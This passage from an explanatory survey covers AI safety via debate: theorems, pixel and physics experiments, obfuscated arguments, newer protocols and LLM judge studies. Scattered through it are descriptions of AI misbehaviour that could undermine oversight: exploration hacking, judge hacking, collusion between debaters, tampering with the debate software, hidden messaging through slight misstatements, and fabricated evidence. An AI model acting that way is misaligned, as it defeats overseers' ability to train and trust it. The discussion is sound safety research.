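Here *q* is the question, the *x*'s are the statements, ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and H is the judge's check. Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀. If the formula is true, Alice can win whatever Bob says, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice says. Perfect play therefore produces the right verdict, and the judge only has to run one quick check at the end.

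Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no errors. It also lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas debates with human judges have to rely on the abilities those judges already have.

Randomness also causes problems. Two debaters can settle the result of a long simulation by repeatedly halving it, as they did with the range of numbers, until they disagree about only one step. But if each step is partly random, Alice can choose outcomes that each look plausible but together produce an extremely improbable result.

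### An experiment with a few pixels

AI systems could not argue well in ordinary language in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, which was hidden from the judge. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They then took turns revealing one pixel each to the judge, who chose between the two digits after four or six pixels.

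The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. The debaters needed no training because a search program with full access to the judge chose their moves, exploring 10,000 possible continuations before each one. In a second version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed to a digit | Debate, liar committed to a digit |
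|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest side won 88.9% of the games, about 78 points more than its equally skilled opponent, even though the researchers counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine wrong digits succeeded. Much of this advantage came from commitment, because a liar who has to defend an 8 throughout cannot switch to a 3 when the revealed pixels start to look like a 3.

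The experiment leaves out most of what makes real debates difficult. Debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them, and the judge had no prior opinions for debaters to appeal to. The baseline was also weak, since random pixels don't show how well the judge would have done with a single advocate choosing them. Most successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8, whereas the judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered across the digits. Irving and colleagues blame a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels belonging to the written digit, so that nobody could point to an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

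They also played an informal version with people, in which the judge had to decide whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel in the whole game. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says that it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would continue above or below the spot. Bob has to invent an explanation, which gives Alice another claim to attack. This continues until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it. The players found it extremely hard to lie successfully. Askell describes a harder trial, in which two people who understood quantum computing argued about an algorithm before judges who did not. The judges seemed to move towards the truth, but she had too little data to be sure.

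### The argument in five premises

If winning a debate is to show that an answer is right, five things have to be true:

1. Training finds near-optimal play.
2. At that level of play, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.
3. The judge can settle the small claim on which the debate ends.
4. The judge's errors are not systematic in a way that a debater can exploit.
5. The debaters do not collude.

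Premises 1 and 3 concern computation, namely what training can find and what a judge with limited time and knowledge can check. Premise 4 concerns persuasion. Premise 2 involves both, because an honest debater has to find the flaw in a lie and then convince the judge that it is a flaw. Premise 5 depends on the debaters' incentives.

### Premise 1: training finds near-optimal play

Self-play had already produced very strong Go and chess programs when Irving and colleagues wrote. Because each player faces an opponent of its own strength, the task gets harder as the player improves. But they knew of no theory showing that self-play should converge to optimal play, and they describe one way it might fail. Both debaters might learn to be honest and then, with no lies to practise on, forget how to expose them. One could then start lying again and win for a while. Making the model debate earlier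 versions of itself sometimes prevents such cycles. Even then, training only gets close to optimal play, and nobody has shown that debaters who are close to it will be honest.

A model might also avoid good strategies on purpose, which is known as *exploration hacking*. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to prove before relying on this kind of training, and they regard exploration hacking as the main obstacle to reaching optimal play. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. If a model never uses a certain counterargument, in order to keep people from learning about it, training can't reward that counterargument, and the debate would still look complete to the judge. Buhl and colleagues propose several tests for exploration hacking but say that nobody yet knows how to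 rule it out, which leaves a major gap in their case.

### Premise 2: it is harder to lie than to refute a lie

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep every new statement consistent with the evidence and with their earlier statements, while an honest opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. The opponent is also a copy of the same model, so it probably knows what the liar knows. They also suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal computations, which would make deliberate lies easy to notice, though not necessarily easy to refute.

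They say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which recommends a different method, asks whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to check.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model in which debate can fail even though nobody can lie about the evidence. For example, two debaters might argue about whether 20 switches are all on, when each is equally likely to be on or off. All 20 are on, but each debater may reveal only ten facts. The honest debater reveals ten switches that are on, and the opponent reveals irrelevant facts. The judge calculates that the other ten switches have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being on, and wrongly sides with the opponent.

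The judge in this example mistakenly treats the evidence as if it had been revealed by chance. A shrewder judge would wonder why the opponent never revealed a switch that was off. In the full 2018 game, the honest debater could also demand that the opponent name such a switch, and the judge could then check it. Kovařík and Carey accept that such commitments are probably critical to debate's success and that their simple model leaves them out.

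Commitments help less against stalling, which Kovařík and Carey also describe. Some misleading points take one statement to make and several to answer, so a debater can keep raising them until the judge runs out of patience. Buhl and colleagues worry most about obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably not tracking the truth if reversing the debaters' speaking order changes the result a great deal. Irving and colleagues propose asking the judge's opinion at several points and considering the debate a failure if that opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end.

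*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), a short theoretical note, shows how much depends on this premise. Its debaters know the correct answer to a two-choice question and care mainly about having their own answer chosen. With two debaters, both give whichever answer is slightly easier to support, even when they would slightly prefer the human to choose the other one. If the truth is slightly harder to support, both therefore give the wrong answer, so no debate takes place and nobody exposes the mistake. With three debaters, the majority decides, and the outcome follows the debaters' own preferences instead. These results apply to perfectly rational players under restrictive assumptions, but they show that adding competition does not automatically favour the truth.

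### Premise 3: the judge can settle the final claim

A judge can sometimes check a step without understanding the subject. Suppose Alice says a proof is wrong and Bob defends it. The proof is several thousand pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice has to name the *first* mistake, so she cannot move to another page whenever Bob defends the one she chose. They narrow the dispute to one inference, perhaps that an object is unique because it is the Y of a particular X and every X has exactly one Y. The judge can see that this follows without knowing what X and Y are.

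Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge may need to read. They use *cross-examination*, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of about a million elementary steps, the judge reads at most 23 bits (binary digits), 20 to locate the step and three to check it. For every problem that debate can solve efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

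Human reasoning often doesn't divide into steps like these. A doctor may reach a diagnosis by weighing a dozen weak signs, none of which settles it. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary, but they are not sure this works in general. It works best when the pieces of evidence are independent, so that the judge can add up their weights. Kovařík and Carey show that even then, the judge's final belief will be off by the difference between the total weights of the evidence each side had no time to mention.

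A judge who sees only the last step can also miss a mistake that lies between steps. Buhl and colleagues give the example of an argument that uses the same word in different senses, so that each part looks valid but the whole is not. They add that an expert may know some things only from long experience and be unable to defend them by deduction. In that case, a debater should be able to win by arguing that the question cannot be settled. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this, but if debaters can win too easily by pleading ignorance, debate will produce no answers.

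### Premise 4: the judge's errors are not exploitable

Buhl and colleagues point out that random errors by the judge should cancel out over many training debates. A systematic error is more dangerous because each win a debater gets by exploiting it makes the debater more likely to use the same trick again. Exploiting the judge's biases or weaknesses in this way is called *judge hacking*, a form of reward hacking. The liar's tendency to choose 8s and 9s in the pixel experiment is a small example.

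The usual defence is that the opponent gains by exposing the trick. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to correct a bias when someone points it out could become less biased, while a judge who enjoys having the bias confirmed would reward debaters for doing so. There may therefore be a threshold of ability above which debate improves a judge's verdicts and below which it makes them worse. The threshold is only an intuition, and nobody knew in 2018 whether most people were above it.

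Irving and colleagues ask what happens if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's rebuttal may depend on facts that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. This problem reflects what psychologists call *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion rather than by whether it is valid. The proposed remedies include training judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and taking a majority vote. A vote corrects individual judges' mistakes but not a bias they share, and a shared bias may be what misled the groups of Argentinian students. Researchers have begun testing for such biases directly. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), for instance, one debater accuses the culprit in a detective story and the other accuses an innocent suspect.

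A very capable system might also manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to do this, so they would keep statements short and rely on Bob to point out the attempt. This defence is weakest against the most dangerous kind of manipulation, which works before Bob can reply.

### Premise 5: the debaters do not collude

In a zero-sum game, Alice and Bob cannot both gain by cooperating. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, instead of training them to win. They rejected this because they had no definition of honesty to build into the reward. Without one, the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies and both be rewarded.

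*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) nevertheless argues for cooperation. In competitive debates between language models, its authors saw debaters present fake evidence and mislead the judge with a confident tone. They propose that both debaters try to supply whatever information the judge is missing, and that the judge get quotations that a program has matched exactly against the source. This may work well for models that already try to follow their instructions, but it doesn't answer the 2018 objection about training. The proposed goal is to reduce uncertainty about the true answer, and a judge who doesn't know that answer can't measure how much a debater has reduced that uncertainty.

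Zero-sum rewards don't guarantee competition. A trained model may pursue something other than the reward, and two copies of one model are likely to have the same goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that debaters who in effect form one agent with its own goal could undo the safety guarantees. Irving and colleagues also suggest that a debater might break into the software that runs the debate and change it so that both sides always win. The other debater could win honestly by reporting the attempt, but would have less reason to do so if it expected to benefit from the change too.

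### Other effects of an honest debate

Even if all five premises hold, they guarantee only that the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually choose among several true arguments that would win. In the vacation debate, for example, Bob could win with arguments that also favour a particular airline.

Holland and colleagues study this in a mathematical model of cross-examination, where Alice must report probabilities and Bob can challenge any that are too far from the truth. Alice can misstate the probabilities by amounts too small to lose her the debate, and so convey information about some other matter. Each report conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Letting Bob look for deviations that persist over several rounds limits how far Alice can misstate the probabilities,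 but it does not eliminate the problem and gives the judge more work.

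## Arguments too long to check

In the debate about prime numbers, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted, because he could count the primes himself. Suppose instead that the range is too long to count, and Bob knows only from a mathematical shortcut that her total is wrong. Each time the range is halved, if just one of her two counts is false, he has to guess which half to dispute. His chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

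Paul Christiano and Elizabeth Barnes encountered this difficulty in 2020, when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. In *Debate update*, they describe an *obfuscated argument*, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it, so nobody can refute the argument step by step.

### Debates about physics

The debaters argued about physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano recruited judges online. They wanted the debates to be hard for the judges, so they kept only those who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

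Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. To stop debaters from dodging questions, they made each side state explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. To stop debaters from using vague words and choosing a convenient meaning later, they let opponents question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. If the debater were an AI, the opponent could question a saved copy of it. The researchers found no similar fix for obfuscated arguments.

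A debater can build an argument too long to check without knowing much about the truth. She picks a smaller claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She asserts that this claim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends each assertion in the same way.

Here is a bare logical version. Suppose somebody has tossed a coin and nobody has seen how it landed. Alice wants to defend the false conclusion that New York is farther north than Rome, so she makes two claims:

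1. The coin landed heads.
2. If the coin landed heads, New York is farther north than Rome.

The two claims together imply her conclusion, which is wrong, so at least one of them is false. The second is false if the coin landed heads. Only the first is false if it landed tails, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when the "if" part is false. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which claim to reject. Barnes and Christiano show that Alice can split both claims again, using new facts that nobody knows, and that exactly one of the resulting four claims will be false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of them false.

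No judge would accept a coin toss as evidence about geography, but the smaller claims in the physics debates were about physics and sounded like something an honest debater would say. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so their evidence comes mainly from their own group's experience.

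### One bad step in a thousand

Suppose Alice gives an argument with 1,000 steps. Every step has to be right, but one is wrong. Bob must pick one step for the judge to check. He doesn't know where the mistake is, so he finds it 0.1% of the time. In the other 99.9% of debates, the judge sees a correct step and Alice wins.

If Alice's argument is sound and Bob is the dishonest one, he also says that there must be a mistake somewhere and picks a step. The judge again sees a long argument, a vague accusation and a correct step. If she initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound, checking one correct step should raise that only to 50.025%. Even 20 random checks would find the bad step, if there were one, only 2% of the time.

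If the judge rejected every long argument in which Bob alleges a hidden mistake, she would stop obfuscated arguments, but a dishonest Bob could defeat every honest long argument by making the same allegation. If half of the arguments are sound, she would be right 50% of the time, compared with 50.05% if she accepted every argument that survives one check.

Honest arguments are often long because experts don't always reach their answers by steps a layperson could follow. A physicist may rely on concepts and instincts learned from hundreds of problems, but in a debate has to replace them with explicit reasoning. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments from their physics debates. Each had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to favour the honest side.

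Bob can sometimes convince the judge that Alice's argument is of a suspicious kind. In another of Barnes and Christiano's examples, a quick mathematical test proves that a certain 617-digit number has smaller factors, without revealing them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater can't reliably say which claim is false without factoring the number. But he may be able to explain to the judge that factoring is very hard and that checking the proof behind the test is much easier, so the failure to find a mistake in that proof is stronger evidence. In the physics debates, an expert's suspicion was more likely to be a feeling that the opponent's approach was messy, which is hard to justify to someone who has never solved such problems.

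Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when a random search would probably find a flaw. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. If 200 of an argument's 1,000 steps had to be wrong for its conclusion to fail, one random check would expose a false conclusion at least 20% of the time, and ten checks would do so at least about 89% of the time.

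This is much weaker than the 2018 theorem, in which debaters with unlimited computing power could settle every question in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano expect debate between realistic debaters to reach only MA, a version of NP in which the checker may use randomness. In practice, that limits debate to questions with a proof short enough for the debaters to write out in full.

### Writing out every step

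One way to prevent hidden flaws is to accept this limit and require the full proof, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) do in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In its basic form, their *doubly-efficient debate* is a cross-examination in which a person judges the step that Bob disputes. Bob can go through all 1,000 steps before he chooses, so he finds the bad one.

The name refers to limits on both the debaters, who must work in polynomial time, and the judge, who must work much faster. For any polynomial-time computation, including one that depends on human judgments along the way, the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the computation is. If an AI system drafts a contract, for instance, a person needs to look at only a fixed number of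 sentences, whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras chose this example because misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions.

A second version of the protocol allows for random variation in people's answers to the same question. The honest side then wins with a probability above one half rather than with certainty, and taking the majority result of repeated debates makes the verdict more reliable.

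The result assumes that the debaters can predict how a person would judge each step, because Bob cannot ask people about all 1,000 of them. It also assumes that they can write the whole argument down. For a large computer program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Doubly-efficient debate therefore gives up the ability to follow one short path through a large tree of possible arguments, which made the 2018 proposal attractive.

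### How little the judge has to read

Once Alice has written everything out, the judge's own share of the work can be very small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2026 work on cross-examination, call the minimum number of bits that a judge must read to decide a problem correctly its *Debate Query Complexity* (DQC). Their main theorem is:

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

Here *f* is a yes-or-no problem, *n* is the length of the question in bits, and O(log *n*) means at most some constant times the logarithm of *n*. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by giving the computer a crib sheet of polynomial length, which may depend on *n* but not on the question itself. By the theorem, the problems in this class are exactly those a judge can decide by reading O(log *n*) bits.

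There is also a minimum number of bits the judge must read. If she reads *k* bits, choosing each based on the ones before, there are fewer than 2ᵏ places she might look. She therefore needs to read at least 20 bits if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question. Choosing bits at random could reduce this minimum by about three at most, if she accepts being wrong up to a third of the time.

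These numbers measure only how much the judge reads. The transcript itself can be enormous, and the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether reading a logarithmic amount is still enough when the debaters have limited computing power, which is when obfuscated arguments arise.

### Estimates in place of accusations

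Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the short path through a large tree without requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*:

1. Alice states an answer and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives each of these claims a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
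4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

If one of Alice's 1,000 steps is wrong and nobody knows which, Bob can give each step a probability of 99.9%. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is off, which is hard because she doesn't know where the mistake is either. In the older format, this shared ignorance protected her.

Alice may know more than that about her own false claims. The proof shows that Bob can still find estimates that she cannot distinguish from the truth, without using much more computing power than she does. He can therefore win on average against a dishonest prover, even when her argument is obfuscated.

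An honest prover can always win too, but only if she has a *stable* argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims cannot overturn the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a scientific claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice truthfully says that 66 do. For the claim to be false, at least 17 of those 66 papers would have to be wrong or irrelevant, leaving 49. For Bob's estimates to be compatible with a false conclusion, the probabilities he gives the 66 papers must average 74% or less (49 divided by 66). Alice knows that the papers are good, so she can pick one on which he is at least 26 points too low.

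If only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad one overturns it. Bob then needs to lower his average estimate only to 98%.

| Alice's honest argument | Claims that must fail to overturn it | Bob's highest average estimate | Error Alice can point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 of 66 | 74% | 26 points |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 of 50 | 98% | 2 points |
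| All 1,000 steps are correct | 1 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

This arithmetic leaves out the details of the scoring, but it shows why the honest 1,000-step argument still fails. No one can judge precisely enough to decide whether a step deserves 99.9% or 100%, though a person might be able to decide between 74% and 100% for a paper.

Prover-estimator debate therefore rejects long arguments that are unstable, whether they are honest or obfuscated, which its designers describe as erring on the side of safety. It would reject a mathematical proof that needs every one of its steps, unless Alice can find a more robust way to break it up. This is easier in software, where she can supply many overlapping tests so that the case for her code doesn't depend on any single one.

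The guarantee against lies also covers only the average question, so a few questions may still be answered wrongly. The proof fixes Alice's strategy and then constructs one for Bob that beats it, whereas in training both would keep changing. An early version of the theorem defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities (how likely one claim is, given others), which made the main result wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version uses each claim's overall probability instead.

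### Random checks on a robust argument

Li, Xun, Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, who devised the example of the 99 papers, propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into smaller ones, but now she also says which of them are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in those claims. The measure, called *fractional block sensitivity* and written ρ, comes from the theory of how many queries an algorithm needs. In the table's three examples, ρ is the number of claims Alice relies on divided by the smallest number that would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion. It is about 4 for the 66 papers, 50 for the 50 papers and 1,000 for the long argument.

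If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob draws one of the claims at random, with more weight on those that matter more to the conclusion, and the process repeats on that claim. After *d* levels, a person judges the last claim drawn.

An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every time. If her answer is false, she loses each run with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever strategy she uses. With a limit of ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, that minimum is one run in 64, so 200 runs would expose her about 96% of the time. If each split produced 99 claims, checking everything across the same three levels would mean judging 970,299 claims.

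This guarantee holds for each question, not only on average. Each debater also has an honest strategy that works regardless of what the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. They prove that the protocol is *instance-optimal*, meaning that for any given tree of claims, no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking people questions can use substantially fewer than ρᵈ questions. Designers who want to accept more delicate arguments would therefore have to know something about how people make judgments. Li and colleagues doubt that the known mathematical techniques for this could apply to people, because these techniques would in effect require reading the code of the human mind.

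Bob does not need to know which claim is false. He samples claims as an auditor samples invoices, and would probably expose a lie, so Alice's victory is evidence for her answer. Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), construct protocols that check some arguments with a single AI system and no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, these work when the result would stay the same despite errors in a small fraction of the human answers, or when those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern.

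### Judges who make mistakes

The theorems about debate assume that the judge answers small questions reliably. In most of them, the human's answer is correct by definition, so if people share a mistaken belief about a small claim, the protocol will carry that mistake into the verdict.

A judge's occasional mistakes also matter when an honest debater has to win many times. If the judge gets a random 1% of the final questions wrong, an honest Alice has only a 13% chance of getting through 200 runs without a loss. The designers could allow a few losses, but a dishonest Alice might lose only one run in 64, so they would need many more runs to tell the two apart.

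The theorems leave out rhetoric by assuming that a person's answer depends only on the question, not on the debaters' tone or what the person read beforehand. A real judge who has just read twenty confident pages may answer differently from one who sees only the final question. Showing that question to someone who hasn't followed the debate might help, but the debaters would still have chosen its wording.

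### One person questioning one model

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) account for the judge's mistakes in their mathematical analysis. They study one person who questions one language model and then decides whether to accept its claim. They call this deliberation, but it is closer to consultancy, except that only successful checks count in the model's favour.

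The person chooses something to check in each round, the model supplies the necessary details, and the person carries out the check. One failed check leads to rejection. The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

where *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a properly performed check, and *c* is the lowest chance that the person performs the check properly. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerable risk of accepting a falsehood. For a risk of 5%, the threshold is 20.

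Zhang and colleagues prove that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, no matter how the model answers. For a true claim, let *a* be the lowest chance that an honest model answers adequately in a given round. The person then accepts the claim with probability at least the product of *a* × *c* over all the rounds, provided there are enough rounds to reach the threshold. An extra check therefore makes a false claim less likely to pass, but a true claim could also fail it.

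Suppose a model draws up a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as not booking a speaker for two sessions at once. If the schedule violates one requirement, checking one at random misses the violation 99% of the time. If the organiser performs 90% of checks properly, q̄ is 0.991, and the evidence reaches 20 only after more than 300 passed checks. Zhang and colleagues give the organiser time for only 20 checks. Even with unlimited time, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule would be close to zero, because 0.9 to the power of 300 is tiny.

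The method does better when each check is likely to expose a mistake. To check a claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers and compare the results. If the product is wrong, this reveals the error at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a person who runs five such checks has a 3.3% risk of accepting a wrong product and accepts a correct one at least 91% of the time. Multiplying out the matrices with the same total effort leaves a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong product. These figures rest on assumed rates of human error, and the advantage disappears if the full multiplication is somewhat easier than assumed.

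The value of *c* has to hold however the model presents its answers, including when it words them to make the check harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume a limit on the harm that rhetoric can do, but did not measure that harm in people.

They did run simulations in which one language model questioned another, without the prescribed checks or the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 difficult science questions. Answers that Sonnet never changed and Haiku accepted were correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, it succeeded in 6% of attempts, and in 9% when they also told it that its questioner was a smaller model.

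The results were much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of its correct ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

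## Do more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

Many theorems about debate describe debaters who play perfectly. Real debaters make mistakes, and some are much more persuasive than others, so researchers can compare judges who hear strong debaters with judges who hear weak ones. In the experiments below, nobody had trained the debaters to win. They differed in skill because some people and models argue better than others, or because researchers used simple techniques such as picking the best of several drafts.

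### Skill and the benefit of being right

This text's own simple model separates a debater's skill from the benefit of having the correct answer. In the model, the correct side wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(a + s_T − s_F)))

Here s_T and s_F are the skills of the debaters arguing for the true and false answers. The truth advantage, *a*, is on the same scale as skill, not in percentage points. If the debaters are equally skilled, the correct side wins 50% of debates when *a* is zero, 60% when it is 0.4 and 75% when it is 1.1. If *a* is 1.1 but the honest debater is less skilled than the opponent by the same amount, the judge is right only half the time. If that skill gap grows to 2, the judge is right 29% of the time. Elo ratings follow the same curve in different units, so an *a* of 1.1 equals about 190 Elo points.

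If both debaters improve equally, s_T and s_F cancel out, and the judge becomes more accurate only if *a* grows too. Either result is plausible. A better advocate for Rome would think of the atlas sooner, but a better advocate for New York might convince the judge that the atlas contains a misprint. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### From no effect to a large one

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write one convincing argument for the correct answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text then chose between the two answers, and the arguments did not make them more accurate. Later that year, Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments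 in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

Michael and colleagues used longer debates and more experienced debaters. Most of their 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. Judges could stop whenever they liked. They were right 84% of the time in debates, compared with 74% in consultancies, and needed fewer rounds (2.7 on average, compared with 4.0). The debates revealed only 3.5% of the hidden story.

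When GPT-4 debated in place of humans, judges were right 78% of the time. Judges were more accurate with skilled human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters, but less accurate with skilled human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants. An advantage for the truthful side that grows with skill would explain the first difference, but either difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 was also a poor debater in that it quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition.

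Michael and colleagues read the human debates in which the judge chose wrongly. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence, so better debaters might have prevented some of these mistakes. But better debaters would also tell better lies. As Michael and colleagues acknowledge, a liar's missed opportunities are hard to spot, because somebody has to think of the better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

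Khan and colleagues measured the effect of skill more directly, by creating 20 AI debaters of different strengths from four language models. Their main technique was *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes up to 32 drafts of an argument and a second model picks the one it predicts will be most persuasive. Neither this second model nor the judge could see the story. The debaters played a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and the researchers calculated two Elo ratings for each debater, one for when it argued for the correct answer and one for when it argued for the wrong one.

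Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage, *a* in the model, was larger for more persuasive debaters. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was more accurate with the higher-rated debaters. With the most persuasive debaters, GPT-4-Turbo was right 76% of the time (an *a* of about 1.1), compared with 48% without hearing any arguments. Human judges were right 88% of the time (an *a* of about 2).

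Best-of-N sampling had the opposite effect in consultancy. As it made consultants more persuasive, their judges became less accurate, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that AI companies had already trained these models to argue well for correct answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. With the strongest consultants, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right only 54% of the time and human judges 78%.

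Higher-rated debaters also quoted longer passages from the story, and a program confirmed more of their quotations as genuine. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common cause was that the debater defending the correct answer had made a weak case, usually by picking poor quotations. Much of the skill these ratings measured may therefore have been skill at finding evidence, which should help an honest debater more than a liar.

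### A weaker link on other questions

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, tested debate on nine sets of questions. Three sets, like the earlier experiments, used an article that only the debaters could read. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and some questions included images. In these six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater in the main experiments, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

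Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies on all tasks. Debate's advantage over judges answering alone was less consistent. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate improved on this baseline for every judge except Gemma 7B. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

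Kenton and colleagues also rated five debaters using Khan and colleagues' method. All five did better when arguing for the correct answer. On questions about an article hidden from the judge, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with skill, and judges were more accurate with stronger debaters. On the other text questions, the advantage showed no clear trend with skill, and judges' accuracy varied little between debaters. Picking the best of four drafts seemed to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating but did not make judges noticeably more accurate. In the model's terms, this would mean both debaters' skill went up and *a* stayed about the same.

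| Experiment | What the judge had not seen | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with no help | Effect of more skilled debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, human judges | Part of the text | Not tested | No gain | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, human judges | The story, except quotations | 84% and 74% | Not tested | 78% to 84%, possibly chance |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judge | The story, except quotations | 76% and 54% | 76% and 48% | Clear gain |
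| Khan and colleagues, human judges | The story, except quotations | 88% and 78% | 88% and 60% | Not tested |
| Kenton and colleagues, AI judges | The article, except quotations | Debate better | Debate better for most judges | Small gain |
| Kenton and colleagues, AI judges | Nothing | Debate better | Small gain, no gain or a loss | Little or none |

### Hidden text

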